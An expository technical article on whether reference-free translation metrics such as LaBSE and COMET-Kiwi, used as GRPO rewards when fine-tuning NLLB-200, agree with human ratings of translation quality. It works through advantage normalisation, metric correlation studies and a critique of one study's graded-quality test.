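# Do automatic translation quality metrics used as reinforcement-learning rewards track human judgements of translation quality?

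## How a translation metric becomes a training reward

Most machine translation systems learn to imitate human translations, through training that makes the human translation of each sentence more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces several translations of a sentence, each one is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. The scores could come from people, but in practice they nearly always come from a *metric*, a program that rates translation quality. The score that training tries to raise is called the *reward*. Raising it may improve the translations or only their scores, depending on how closely the metric matches the judgement of people who know both languages.

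Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) built a fairly simple version of this arrangement in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*. They trained NLLB-200, an open translation model for about 200 languages, to translate English into 13 others, including Basque and Tibetan. The reward was the unweighted average of two metric scores: LaBSE, which measures how close the translation is to the source in meaning, and COMET-Kiwi, which predicts the rating a human judge would give. The training used no human translations, and no one scored any output until training had ended.

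### How people rate translations

Human judgements of translations are usually expressed as numbers too, and those numbers depend on the rating method. Much of the evidence comes from WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, where many teams submit systems to a common evaluation. Its organisers have used three rating protocols in recent years.

In *direct assessment* (DA), a rater scores the translation from 0 to 100. This is quick, and bilingual speakers can do it without special training, but the scores vary a lot.

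*MQM* (Multidimensional Quality Metrics) is a procedure for human evaluation. Raters mark each error and assign it a category (accuracy, fluency, terminology and so on) and a severity, and a formula converts these marks into a score. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) set the weights at 1 for a minor error, 5 for a major one, 0.1 for a minor punctuation error, and 25 for a passage too garbled to analyse. They counted at most five errors per passage, so their scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). WMT now writes the penalties as negative numbers, so higher scores are better.

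*Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) describes an intermediate method, ESA, in which raters mark errors as major or minor without categorising them, then score the translation from 0 to 100 with their marks in view. In WMT's guidance, 0 means broken, 33 flawed, 66 good and 100 perfect. In one of the paper's examples, "I've entered the burrata dimension" was translated into German with a verb that means typing something in, and the annotator gave it 70. The mistake affects two separate words, so an MQM-style count penalises it twice. The paper cites cases like this as a reason to prefer the rater's own score to the formula.

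A metric's correlation with human judgement also depends on who does the rating and which protocol they use. Freitag and colleagues had professional translators re-rate the output of the 2020 WMT systems with MQM. For Chinese to English, WMT had used crowd workers, who ranked one of the human reference translations last of nine entries. The professionals ranked it second of ten, behind only the other human translation. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals more closely than the crowd workers did.

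### Why a program has to supply the reward

MQM needs trained experts, and Kocmi and colleagues paid them twice as much per hour as their other annotators. In their study, the median time per paragraph, averaged over annotators, was 49 seconds for MQM and 34 seconds for ESA. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) attributes the saving mainly to dropping the error categories.

In the shorter training schedule of Garcia-Estrada and colleagues, each step takes one source sentence and 12 candidate translations of it. A run lasts about 3,000 steps, so it produces about 36,000 translations to score for one language and one model size. At 34 seconds each, ESA would take about 340 hours, though single sentences should go faster than the paragraphs that Kocmi and colleagues timed. The longer schedule has 10,000 steps and 120,000 candidates. For comparison, the study by Freitag and colleagues was by far the largest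 public one of its kind at the time, and its English–German half has about 42,500 ratings.

More annotators would not help much. The model is updated after each step and then produces the next candidates, so at most twelve people could work at once, and they would have to wait between steps for the next twelve sentences. Every rerun with a changed setting would need a new set of ratings. A single human score is also a noisy training signal. When two separate groups of annotators rated the same translations with ESA, their scores correlated at only 0.48.

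A metric can score translations without the wait for human ratings. A *reference-based* metric compares the translation with one written by a human translator, while a *reference-free* metric, also called quality estimation, uses only the source and the translation. A reference-based reward therefore requires a human translation of every training sentence, and a model could also be trained to imitate those translations directly. With a reference-free reward, source text is enough, and for their longer runs Garcia-Estrada and colleagues used 10,000 English news sentences and no text in the target languages. They note that LaBSE and COMET-Kiwi were themselves trained on large collections of translated text, so the method still depends on human translations indirectly. The scores may be unreliable for a language missing from the metrics' training data.

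Before this study, Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models*, had trained models to translate English into German and French, using different metrics as the reward. Neural metrics, which learn from human ratings, worked better as rewards than BLEU, an older metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference. A reference-free reward worked "surprisingly well". However, they measured the results with automatic metrics, including the ones they had trained on, so the results are only indirect evidence about translation quality.

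Two reference-based metrics come up again and again in such evaluations:

- *chrF++* counts the short sequences of characters and words that a translation shares with a human reference and combines the counts into a score from 0 to 100. It involves no neural network and has nothing in common with LaBSE or COMET-Kiwi, which is why Garcia-Estrada and colleagues made it their main measure of progress. It also marks down a good translation that happens to use different words from the reference.
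- *COMET-22* is a neural network that takes the source, the translation and a reference and predicts a DA rating, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. Its developers trained it on the same ratings as COMET-Kiwi. The two are close relatives, and a rise in COMET-22 after training on COMET-Kiwi is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### One step of GRPO

The NLLB study used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models on mathematics problems. PPO, the usual method before GRPO, trains a second network, about the same size as the language model, to predict what score to expect, and compares each answer's actual score with that prediction. GRPO drops the second network and instead compares each answer's score with the average for several answers sampled from the same prompt.

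In reinforcement learning the model under training is the *policy*. One step on NLLB-200 goes like this:

1. The policy translates one English sentence 12 times. It picks words at random according to its own probabilities, at a temperature of 1.2, a setting that gives unlikely words a better chance than usual. The 12 translations are the *candidate group*.
2. LaBSE and COMET-Kiwi score each candidate, and the average of the two scores is its reward, r_i.
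3. Each candidate gets an *advantage*, `A_i = (r_i − mean) / (std + ε)`. The mean and the standard deviation are those of the group's 12 rewards. The constant ε, here 0.0001, prevents division by something close to zero.
4. The update makes candidates with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, with a push in proportion to the size of the advantage.

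Clipping removes any further gain once a candidate has become 20% more probable, or 20% less probable if its advantage is negative. *DeepSeekMath* measures this change relative to the policy that sampled the group, whereas the formula in Garcia-Estrada and colleagues measures it relative to the original NLLB-200. A small penalty also discourages drift from the original model. The advantage applies to the whole translation, so one bad word among eleven good ones is made more or less probable along with the rest.

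The candidates are also much worse than the translations a user would see, because NLLB-200 normally searches for a highly probable translation instead of sampling. When Garcia-Estrada and colleagues sampled from the untrained model at temperature 1.2, its chrF++ fell from 47.6 to 30.0 on Basque and from 51.0 to 27.9 on Arabic. At least early in training, the reward has to rank translations of this quality.

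### What survives the division

In a group of four candidates with rewards 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74, the mean is 0.77 and the standard deviation is about 0.022. The top candidate is 0.03 above the mean, so its advantage is about +1.34. The table shows the other three candidates' advantages, along with two more groups.

| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.80, 0.78, 0.76, 0.74 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
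| Wide | 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 | +1.34, +0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| Nearly identical | 0.7703, 0.7701, 0.7699, 0.7697 | +0.93, +0.31, −0.31, −0.93 |

(These figures divide by n inside the standard deviation. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on this convention. With n − 1, the values for the narrow and wide groups become ±1.16 and ±0.39.)

The wide group has five times the spread of the narrow one but gets the same advantages. Only the order of the candidates and their relative spacing affect the policy, so the absolute level of the scores does not matter either. If COMET-Kiwi scored every Yoruba translation 0.15 too low, each reward would fall by half of that, 0.075, because LaBSE supplies the other half of the average. The group's mean would also fall by 0.075, so no advantage would change. A metric can therefore be badly calibrated from one language to the next and still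 be a good reward. But even when all twelve translations in a group are poor, training reinforces the highest-scoring one.

An error that affects some candidates more than others does not cancel out. Suppose the metric overrates long sentences and adds 0.03 to the third candidate's reward. In the narrow group, its reward rises from 0.76 to 0.79 and its advantage from −0.45 to about +0.55, so training promotes a translation it should have demoted. In the wide group, the same error leaves the candidate's advantage at about −0.25, which still has the correct sign. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain that when GRPO is used for translation, a wrongly ordered pair pushes the policy in the wrong direction, while identical scores give it nothing to learn from. They also tested metrics on Chinese–English translations rated by professionals. A much larger version of COMET-Kiwi ordered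 58% of pairs as the raters did, against 39% for random scores. (Chance is below 50% because the raters tied some pairs, and a metric with finely graded scores almost never produces a tie.) The metric therefore did well above chance, but would still often push the policy in the wrong direction.

The nearly identical group is worrying because its top candidate still gets +0.93, even though the group's rewards span only six ten-thousandths of a point, a difference no reader could be expected to notice. The constant ε has a noticeable effect only when the standard deviation falls to about the size of ε, and Garcia-Estrada and colleagues did see long runs collapse when the rewards in a group bunched together. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows mathematically that, for a given amount of noise, the minimum error in the estimated update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, so halving a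 group's standard deviation quadruples the minimum error. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case from training film recommenders. If the reward is the share of 40 people who suggested a title, a title with one vote can get the same advantage as a title with all 40. They call this a worst case, not the typical outcome.

One remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this on a chat model trained with a learned, noisy reward, and the model's win rate on a standard benchmark, judged by GPT-4o, rose from 57.0% to 61.2%. The change made little difference on mathematics problems, where the reward is simply right or wrong. The experiment involved no translation, but the result probably carries over, because a translation metric looks much more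 like the chat reward than the mathematics one. However, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that without the division, prompts on which only a few attempts succeed count for less, and the model may have the most to learn from those prompts.

### Single translations and whole systems

Researchers evaluate metrics at two levels. At the *segment level*, they test whether a metric scores individual passages as people do. At the *system level*, they average each translation system's scores over a whole test set and test whether the metric ranks the better system higher. Results at the two levels can differ widely. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the language model GPT-4.1 was in the top group of automatic judges at the system level but ranked 18th at the segment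 level. Averaging explains at least part of this difference, since random errors on single passages cancel out over a test set.

GRPO depends on how well a metric works at the segment level, specifically how well it ranks translations of the same sentence, because those are the only translations GRPO compares. Random errors in the metric partly average out over thousands of training steps, but systematic errors accumulate. WMT's current segment-level measure also compares only translations of the same source, so it is the closest public evaluation to what GRPO requires. It is still not a close match, because WMT compares the best outputs of around 20 different systems, while GRPO compares candidates sampled from one model at a high temperature.

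### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who say that a metric "tracks human judgement" may have any of these in mind:

- Do its scores agree with people's on ordinary translations, from systems that nobody tuned to it?
- Do they still agree on translations that training has pushed towards high scores?
- When the score rises, do people notice a better translation?

Most published correlations between metric scores and human judgements come from ordinary translations. They provide little evidence of how reliable a metric is for a policy trained for 3,000 steps to raise its score, because training pushes the policy towards translations that the metric scores too highly.

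Some teams at WMT now tune their systems on automatic metrics, so Lavie and colleagues recalculated the system-level results using only systems that were unlikely to have been tuned this way. On a scale where 1 is full agreement with the human raters, COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and COMET-Kiwi from 0.526 to 0.551. The score for chrF, which few teams still optimise, barely changed (0.789 to 0.786). We would expect this pattern if tuning on a metric makes it a less reliable measure of translation quality. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, though, because leaving systems out also changes the mix that remains, and the largest rise was in a dummy metric that ignores the source text, which nobody has an obvious reason to optimise.

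Whether people notice a difference in metric score depends partly on its size. Lavie and colleagues estimated how large the gap between two systems must be for an 80% chance that human raters also find a significant difference in the same direction. They estimated that a much smaller gap gives the same chance of a significant difference in the metric's own scores.

| Metric | Gap that matches a significant human difference | Gap that is significant on the metric itself |
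|---|---|---|
| chrF | 2.8 | 0.66 |
| COMET-22 | 0.017 | 0.0041 |
| COMET-Kiwi | 0.048 | 0.0046 |

A gain in COMET-Kiwi can be statistically significant even when it is a tenth of the size that usually corresponds to a difference people can confirm. Lavie and colleagues warn against using such size thresholds in place of human evaluation. The thresholds also come from comparisons between different teams' systems, so if a policy has trained on COMET-Kiwi directly, a rise of 0.048 is probably weaker evidence of better translation than the table suggests.

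## What LaBSE and COMET-Kiwi compute

LaBSE and COMET-Kiwi, the two metrics used to compute the reward in the NLLB study, are neural networks that take a source sentence and a translation and return a number, usually between 0 and 1. Researchers at Google built LaBSE to find sentences that are translations of each other among billions on the web. The translation company Unbabel and the university Instituto Superior Técnico built COMET-Kiwi to predict how a person would rate a translation.

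### LaBSE's matching task

An *encoder* is a network that turns a text into a list of numbers, its *embedding*, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. LaBSE has two encoders, one for the source and one for the translation (Feng, Yang and colleagues, *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding*, 2020). They share the same parameters and handle every language. Each encoder reads only its own sentence and turns it into 768 numbers, which define an arrow of length 1 in a space with 768 dimensions. The LaBSE score is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

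Feng and colleagues started from a network that had already learned to fill in missing words, using 17 billion sentences and 6 billion translation pairs. They then trained it to match sentences with their translations. Each training batch held 4,096 translation pairs, and for each sentence the network had to score the true translation above the other 4,095 candidates in the batch. It did this in both directions, from source to translation and back. *LEALLA* (2023), a paper on smaller models of the same kind, writes out the loss for one sentence in one direction:

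`L = −log [ e^(s − m) / (e^(s − m) + Σ e^(s_n)) ]`

Here s is the similarity between the sentence and its true translation, the s_n are its similarities to the other candidates, and m is a *margin*, which Feng and colleagues set at 0.3. The loss subtracts the margin from the true translation's similarity. Suppose the true translation has a similarity of 0.80 and a wrong sentence has 0.60. The ranking is already correct, but subtracting the margin lowers 0.80 to 0.50, which is below 0.60, so training continues to push the two apart. (This leaves out a scaling constant.) Without the margin, the models picked the right translation from a huge pool of United Nations sentences about 60% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the finished LaBSE.

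LaBSE's training data contained no quality ratings. Annotators did mark a small sample of sentence pairs from the web as good or bad, but Feng and colleagues used those marks only to set the threshold of a filter on the training corpus. In the matching task, every pair that passed the filter counted as fully right and every other combination as fully wrong.

Most of the wrong answers were also easy to rule out. If the source sentence is about a bridge that opened in 1994, nearly all of the other 4,095 candidates are about something else. They would hardly ever include a translation that gives the year as 1995, so the network got little training in scoring such a translation much lower than the correct one. GRPO's candidate groups are full of these near misses, because all twelve candidates translate the same sentence.

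Feng and colleagues similarly suspected that the matching task was too easy after a larger version of LaBSE did no better than the original. They added three deceptively similar wrong answers to each Spanish example, but accuracy fell, perhaps because memory limits forced them to use smaller batches. They also tested LaBSE on pairs of English sentences that people had rated for similarity of meaning. Its scores correlated with the ratings at 0.728, against 0.825 for the best of the other general-purpose encoders. They suggested that training on translation pairs had made LaBSE good at detecting equivalence but not at "distinguishing between fine grained degrees of meaning overlap", which is mainly what a reward for GRPO has to do.

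### How LaBSE compares with human ratings

A few studies have compared LaBSE scores with human ratings of translations or other sentence pairs across languages, and found fairly low correlations. *Samanantar* (2021), which presents a collection of sentence pairs for 11 Indian languages, reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between LaBSE scores and human ratings of how similar the paired sentences are in meaning. However, those pairs came from a corpus and were not competing translations of the same sentence.

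In *IndicMT Eval*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2022) had language experts mark errors, MQM-style, in actual system output, with 1,400 translations from English into each of five Indian languages. LaBSE correlated with the resulting scores at 0.345 on average, about the same as chrF++ (0.348) and well below the best learned metric (0.557). *How Good is Zero-Shot MT Evaluation for Low Resource Indian Languages?* (Singh, Sai and colleagues, 2024) is a similar study of four other Indian languages, with 250 translations per language. The correlations there were 0.258 for LaBSE and 0.378 for COMET-Kiwi.

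These figures may not apply to LaBSE as the NLLB study uses it. Sai and colleagues do not say whether they compared each translation with the source or with a human reference. The other embedding metrics on their list need a reference, so LaBSE probably used one too. Several of the same researchers worked on the later study.

Sai and colleagues also looked separately at translations with only accuracy errors, such as a mistranslated or missing word, and at translations with only fluency errors, such as bad grammar or spelling. Averaged over the five languages, LaBSE's rank correlation with the experts was 0.32 for accuracy and 0.08 for fluency. This fits LaBSE's training, where a clumsy sentence with the right meaning would still be a much better match than the 4,095 sentences about other things.

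*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest evidence to the NLLB study because it used translations by the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200, one of the two models that Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained. Professional translators marked *hallucinations* (content unrelated to the source) and *omissions* in 18 translation directions. Dale and colleagues then measured how often a metric ranked the more severe of two cases as worse, where 0.5 is chance. For the two problems together, LaBSE scored 0.75 when used to compare source and translation directly, and COMET-QE, an older relative of COMET-Kiwi, scored 0.66. LaBSE was better at detecting hallucinations (0.78) than omissions (0.64). The test did not cover ordinary mistranslations, and Dale and colleagues chose many of the examples because automatic detectors, including LaBSE, had given them bad scores.

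All of these studies compare translations of different source sentences, which GRPO never does. This can make a metric look worse than it would be as a reward. In one of Dale and colleagues' English–Spanish examples, LaBSE scored a correct translation of "Jeez" at 0.48 and a translation that dropped the second of two sentences at 0.79. Ranking these two in the wrong order lowers the metric's measured agreement with people, but it would do no harm in training because GRPO would never put them in the same candidate group.

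### COMET-Kiwi's predicted rating

*CometKiwi* (Rei, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) joins the source and the translation into one text and passes it through a single encoder. The version relevant here uses InfoXLM, a multilingual network with 24 layers and about 550 million parameters. In every layer, the representation of each word can draw on all the words of both sentences, so the network can in principle detect whether a source word has a counterpart in the translation. LaBSE has no such step because it reduces each sentence to a single vector before comparing the two.

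COMET-Kiwi then mixes the layers' outputs, using weights learned in training, and summarises the pair with the vector for a marker at the start of the text. A small two-layer network, the *regression head*, turns this summary into a score ŷ. Training moves ŷ towards the human rating y by minimising the loss `½(y − ŷ)²`.

Rei and colleagues trained the model on ratings in two stages. The first used 657,000 direct assessment (DA) ratings in 24 language pairs, which WMT collected from 2017 to 2019, along with human reference translations. The second used MLQE-PE, a corpus of rated translations, with only the source and the translation as input. This raised the InfoXLM model's average rank correlation with DA ratings over 12 language pairs from 0.608 to 0.635.

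In *Scaling up COMETKIWI*, a year later, Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) trained new versions on over 940,000 samples in 38 language pairs. The data included DA ratings of translations from English into five Indian languages and MQM annotations for English–German and Chinese–English. They rescaled the ratings so that 0 stood for a random translation and 1 for a perfect one. They also released two much larger models, with 3.5 and 10.7 billion parameters.

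Garcia-Estrada and colleagues cite both papers without naming the version they used. It was probably one of the small ones, if their memory figure includes the reward models. They report peak memory use of about 4 GB for training the smaller NLLB-200, and even the 3.5-billion-parameter model would need 7 GB at the usual two bytes per parameter.

COMET-Kiwi therefore has a much more direct connection to human judgement than LaBSE. But its loss rewards accurate scores over the whole training set, and a model can achieve those without being able to rank translations of the same sentence. Take two source sentences, one easy and one hard, with two translations each:

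| | Human rating | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sentence, translation 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Easy sentence, translation 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Hard sentence, translation 1 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Hard sentence, translation 2 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The predictions are never off by more than 0.05 and correlate with the ratings at 0.98. They would be useless as a reward for GRPO, because both translations of each sentence get the same score. COMET-Kiwi is not this bad, but some of its agreement with human raters may come from detecting which sentences are hard to translate.

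### The case for averaging them

The hybrid reward for a source sentence x and a candidate translation y_i is

`r(x, y_i) = ½ (LaBSE(x, y_i) + COMET-Kiwi(x, y_i))`

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues include LaBSE to stop the policy from drifting towards translations that read well but are unfaithful to the source, and COMET-Kiwi to provide a richer signal that is closer to human judgements of quality. The finding that LaBSE responds to accuracy errors but hardly at all to fluency errors fits these roles. The researchers chose equal weights as the default for all languages after trying five weightings on translations of graded quality, and left training runs with other weights to future work.

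They also found that the two scores correlated at 0.528 over 5,060 translations by the untrained model into Basque, Bengali, Yoruba and Traditional Chinese. They conclude from this that the metrics are not redundant and that the combination "captures quality dimensions neither component covers alone".

The first half of that conclusion is sound. A correlation of 0.528 means that the two scores share about 28% of their variance, so neither could replace the other. The second half doesn't follow. The scores could differ because each picks up something real that the other misses, or because one is noisy, so the correlation alone isn't a reason to average them.

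How much the average helps depends on how well each metric agrees with people, which the 0.528 does not tell us. Suppose the two scores vary equally widely. If COMET-Kiwi correlates with human judgement at a and LaBSE at b, their average correlates with it at

`(a + b) / √(2 + 2 × 0.528)`, or about `(a + b) / 1.75`

The table shows what happens when a is 0.50:

| COMET-Kiwi with people | LaBSE with people | Average with people |
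|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

In every row the two metrics correlate with each other at 0.528. Averaging them helps in the first row, makes no difference in the second, and hurts in the third. If COMET-Kiwi is the better metric, an equal average beats COMET-Kiwi alone only when LaBSE's correlation with human judgements is more than about 75% of COMET-Kiwi's. Giving LaBSE a smaller weight would lower this threshold, but once LaBSE's correlation falls to 0.528 times COMET-Kiwi's (0.26 in this example), adding it at any positive weight no longer improves on COMET-Kiwi alone.

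In Singh and colleagues' results, LaBSE's correlation was 68% of COMET-Kiwi's. Putting their averages into the formula gives about 0.36 for the combination, against 0.378 for COMET-Kiwi alone. This estimate is rough because it borrows the 0.528 from other languages, assumes equal spread, and relies on LaBSE scores that may have used a reference. Still, it shows that averaging the two metrics won't necessarily help.

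Another problem with the 0.528 correlation is that it pools four languages and many source sentences. If both metrics give hard sentences low scores, their scores will correlate over the whole collection even if they rank the translations of each sentence completely differently. If one metric tends to give Yoruba high scores and the other low ones, the pooled correlation will instead understate how well their scores correlate within a group. GRPO subtracts each group's mean, so only the correlation within groups matters for training, and Garcia-Estrada and colleagues don't report it. Their 5,060 translations also can't all have come in complete training groups of 12, because 5,060 is not a multiple of 12.

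The argument that LaBSE protects against unfaithful translations doesn't depend on any of this. A second metric that rates ordinary translations inaccurately could still be worth including if it gave low scores to the bad translations that the first one overrates. Testing this would require examining the translations a policy produces when it is trained on COMET-Kiwi alone.

### Equal weights and unequal influence

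When the two metrics rank a pair of candidates differently, the hybrid reward gives the same order as the metric with the larger score difference. A metric whose scores vary more within a group therefore has more influence on the ranking, whatever the nominal weights.

COMET-Kiwi might rank four candidate translations A, B, C, D, with neighbouring scores only 0.01 apart. LaBSE might put D first and A last, with much larger gaps between scores.

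| Candidate | COMET-Kiwi | LaBSE | Hybrid reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.760 | −1.09 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.795 | +0.30 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.770 | −0.69 |
| D | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.825 | +1.49 |

The hybrid order is D, B, C, A, the same as LaBSE's. Training would make D more probable and A less probable, although COMET-Kiwi ranks A first and D last. LaBSE's standard deviation in this group is about 0.059 and COMET-Kiwi's is about 0.011, so with equal weights LaBSE has roughly five times as much influence on the hybrid score. If COMET-Kiwi had the wider spread, the hybrid order would follow its ranking instead.

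One fix is to put both metrics on the same scale before averaging, by subtracting each metric's mean within the group and dividing by its standard deviation. In the example, B then ranks first, which is a reasonable compromise because it is second on both metrics. D and A nearly tie in the middle, and C is last.

But this rescaling can magnify noise, as GRPO's own division by the standard deviation does. If the four translations are about equally good, COMET-Kiwi's differences of 0.01 may be meaningless, and rescaling would give them as much influence as LaBSE's much larger ones. With the plain average, a metric whose scores barely differ between candidates has little effect on the result, which is often what we would want.

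Garcia-Estrada and colleagues do not report how widely each score varies within a candidate group, so we can't say which metric has more influence in their training runs. Sai and colleagues found that scores from metrics based on cosine similarity tend to cluster near the top of their scale. If LaBSE scores also do this within candidate groups, COMET-Kiwi probably determines the order in most cases where the two metrics disagree. The balance may also shift during training. For instance, once the policy gets high LaBSE scores for nearly every candidate, those scores will be close together and COMET-Kiwi will have more influence on the order.

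A wide spread of scores doesn't show that a metric is informative, either. *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026) reports LaBSE scores for 24,999 sentence pairs in Kokborok, a language of northeast India that was missing from LaBSE's training data. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.216, but manual inspection found acceptable translations at every score level, including below 0.1. Those pairs had different source sentences, so the spread could be smaller within a group of translations of the same sentence. Even a quarter of 0.216, though, would roughly match LaBSE's spread in the example above, and would outweigh COMET-Kiwi's small differences in the same way.

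## Testing a reward on translations of graded quality

Before training, a researcher can use the reward to score several translations of one sentence, whose relative quality is already known, and check whether the scores follow the same order. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues did this for LaBSE, COMET-Kiwi and mixtures of the two. They call such a set of translations a *quality cline* and the strength of the correlation between reward and quality *discriminability*.

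### Six versions of each sentence

The sentences came from FLORES-200, a benchmark of English sentences with human translations in about 200 languages. For each target language, Garcia-Estrada and colleagues took 50 sentences and scored six versions of each: the human translation (rank 1), four progressively degraded variants (ranks 2 to 5) and a nonsensical candidate (rank 6).

They then calculated Pearson's r between reward and rank. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Because rank 1 is the best translation, a good reward has a negative r. A value of −1 would mean the reward falls by the same amount from each rank to the next worse one.

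The published means leave out Tibetan. The last column of this table adds it back, using the individual results in the paper's appendix.

| Reward | Mean r, 12 languages | Mean r with Tibetan |
|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | −0.902 | −0.901 |
| Hybrid (equal weights) | −0.930 | −0.926 |
| COMET-Kiwi | −0.908 | −0.848 |

According to the appendix text, |r| is above 0.81 for every combination of language and weighting, but the appendix table lists r as −0.119 for COMET-Kiwi on Tibetan. The claim holds for the other twelve languages, so the researchers probably had only those in mind. A correlation of −0.119 is close to no relationship, even though the translations ranged from a human translation to nonsense. COMET-Kiwi supplied half of the reward when the researchers trained on Tibetan.

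They tried five weightings of the two metrics, with mean r between −0.90 and −0.94, and conclude that the exact weights matter little. That may be right, but since every weighting passed, the test could also be too easy to show which one is best.

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues don't explain how they degraded the variants. If they deleted or shuffled words, for example, the errors in the middle levels may look nothing like the ones NLLB-200 makes. They also don't say whether they calculated r sentence by sentence or over all 300 translations at once. Pooling the translations would probably make the reward look worse than it is, because differences between easy and hard sentences add scatter unrelated to rank.

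### How a blind reward gets −0.93

Suppose a reward gives the six versions of a sentence these scores, from best to worst: 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.60, 0.35, 0.10. It can't distinguish the human translation from the first two degraded variants. The mean score is 0.60 and the mean rank is 3.5, so

`r = Σ(score − 0.60)(rank − 3.5) / √(Σ(score − 0.60)² × Σ(rank − 3.5)²) = −2.75 / √(0.50 × 17.5) ≈ −0.93`

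The hybrid reward's mean r of −0.93 doesn't show whether it distinguishes among the best three levels.

A simple alternative is to count how many of the five neighbouring pairs (ranks 1 and 2, ranks 2 and 3, and so on) the reward orders correctly. The table compares the two measures on five invented rewards.

| Reward | Scores, best to worst | r | Neighbouring pairs in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind at the top | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.60, 0.35, 0.10 | −0.93 | 3 of 5 |
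| Backwards at the top | 0.84, 0.85, 0.86, 0.60, 0.35, 0.10 | −0.92 | 3 of 5 |
| Only two scores | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | −0.88 | 1 of 5 |
| Nonsense detector | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.30 | −0.65 | 1 of 5 |
| Right order, uneven gaps | 0.90, 0.89, 0.88, 0.87, 0.86, 0.10 | −0.69 | 5 of 5 |

The last reward puts every translation in the right order, yet its r is far weaker than that of the reward that ranks the best three backwards, because Pearson's r depends on the spacing of the scores as well as their order. For GRPO, the order matters more. In a group of the best three translations, the backwards reward would give the worst an advantage of about +1.2 and the human translation about −1.2. The last reward would still rank all three correctly, despite the uneven gaps between its scores.

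Spacing also complicates the comparison between the hybrid and its components. If LaBSE's scores bunch near the top of its scale and COMET-Kiwi's near the bottom, their average will be more evenly spaced than either. Its r can then improve without any pair changing order. This could explain part of the hybrid's 0.02 lead over COMET-Kiwi.

### What nonsense adds to the result

The two ends of the scale are very far apart, and this makes a strong correlation easier to get. In Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024), *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, the researchers gave COMET-Kiwi three kinds of worthless output, along with the output of a real translation system. These are the average scores for two of their translation directions:

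| Output | English to German | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Real system | 0.800 | 0.791 |
| Empty line | 0.315 | 0.319 |
| Fluent but unrelated sentence | 0.333 | 0.341 |
| Unrelated sentence with its words shuffled | 0.232 | 0.325 |

If the nonsensical candidate in the NLLB study resembled these, COMET-Kiwi probably scored it about half a point below the human translation in languages it handles well. The nonsense detector in the earlier table shows that this gap alone is enough to produce an r of −0.65.

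Other kinds of bad output are harder to detect. *MSLC24* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2024) paired ten English passages with human translations into German, the intended language, and Spanish. COMET-Kiwi scored the Spanish higher in six of the ten cases. It has no input that specifies the target language, so a good translation into the wrong language can get a high score. Ten passages are very few, but a graded test with a wrong-language translation as its worst candidate could have given quite different results.

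Metric scores correlate much less with human ratings when all the translations are reasonably good. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) compared metric scores with MQM ratings of English–German output from WMT 2023, where higher ratings are better. COMET-Kiwi's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.56 over a pool of translations of different sources, 0.41 among translations of the same source, and 0.18 among translations of the same source once translations with major errors were excluded.

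The last figure overstates the problem somewhat, because raters often give several good translations the same score, leaving little or no order for a metric to match. Even so, 0.41 and 0.18 are far below the 0.908 that COMET-Kiwi averages on the graded test. Much of the gap probably comes from the difference in the range of quality, though the languages and the statistic also differ. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), which compares metrics with human judgements on translations of the ancient Greek physician Galen, likewise reports that the strength of the correlation depends closely on how much quality varies in the test set.

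### Early and late in training

A reward that can only separate bad translations from better ones can still teach the policy to avoid the bad ones, because at the start of training the policy's random samples vary widely and many are much worse than its normal output. On Basque, the samples average 30.03 chrF++, compared with 47.64 for the normal output.

For example, if four candidates resemble levels 3 to 6 of the scale, the blind reward gives them 0.85, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10. This ranks all four correctly, so the reward works as intended here.

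As the policy improves, more of its candidates will resemble the top quality levels, and a reward that cannot distinguish those levels will stop helping. Its scores for these candidates would differ by tiny, irrelevant amounts, which GRPO would scale up into full-sized advantages, so the policy would learn from noise.

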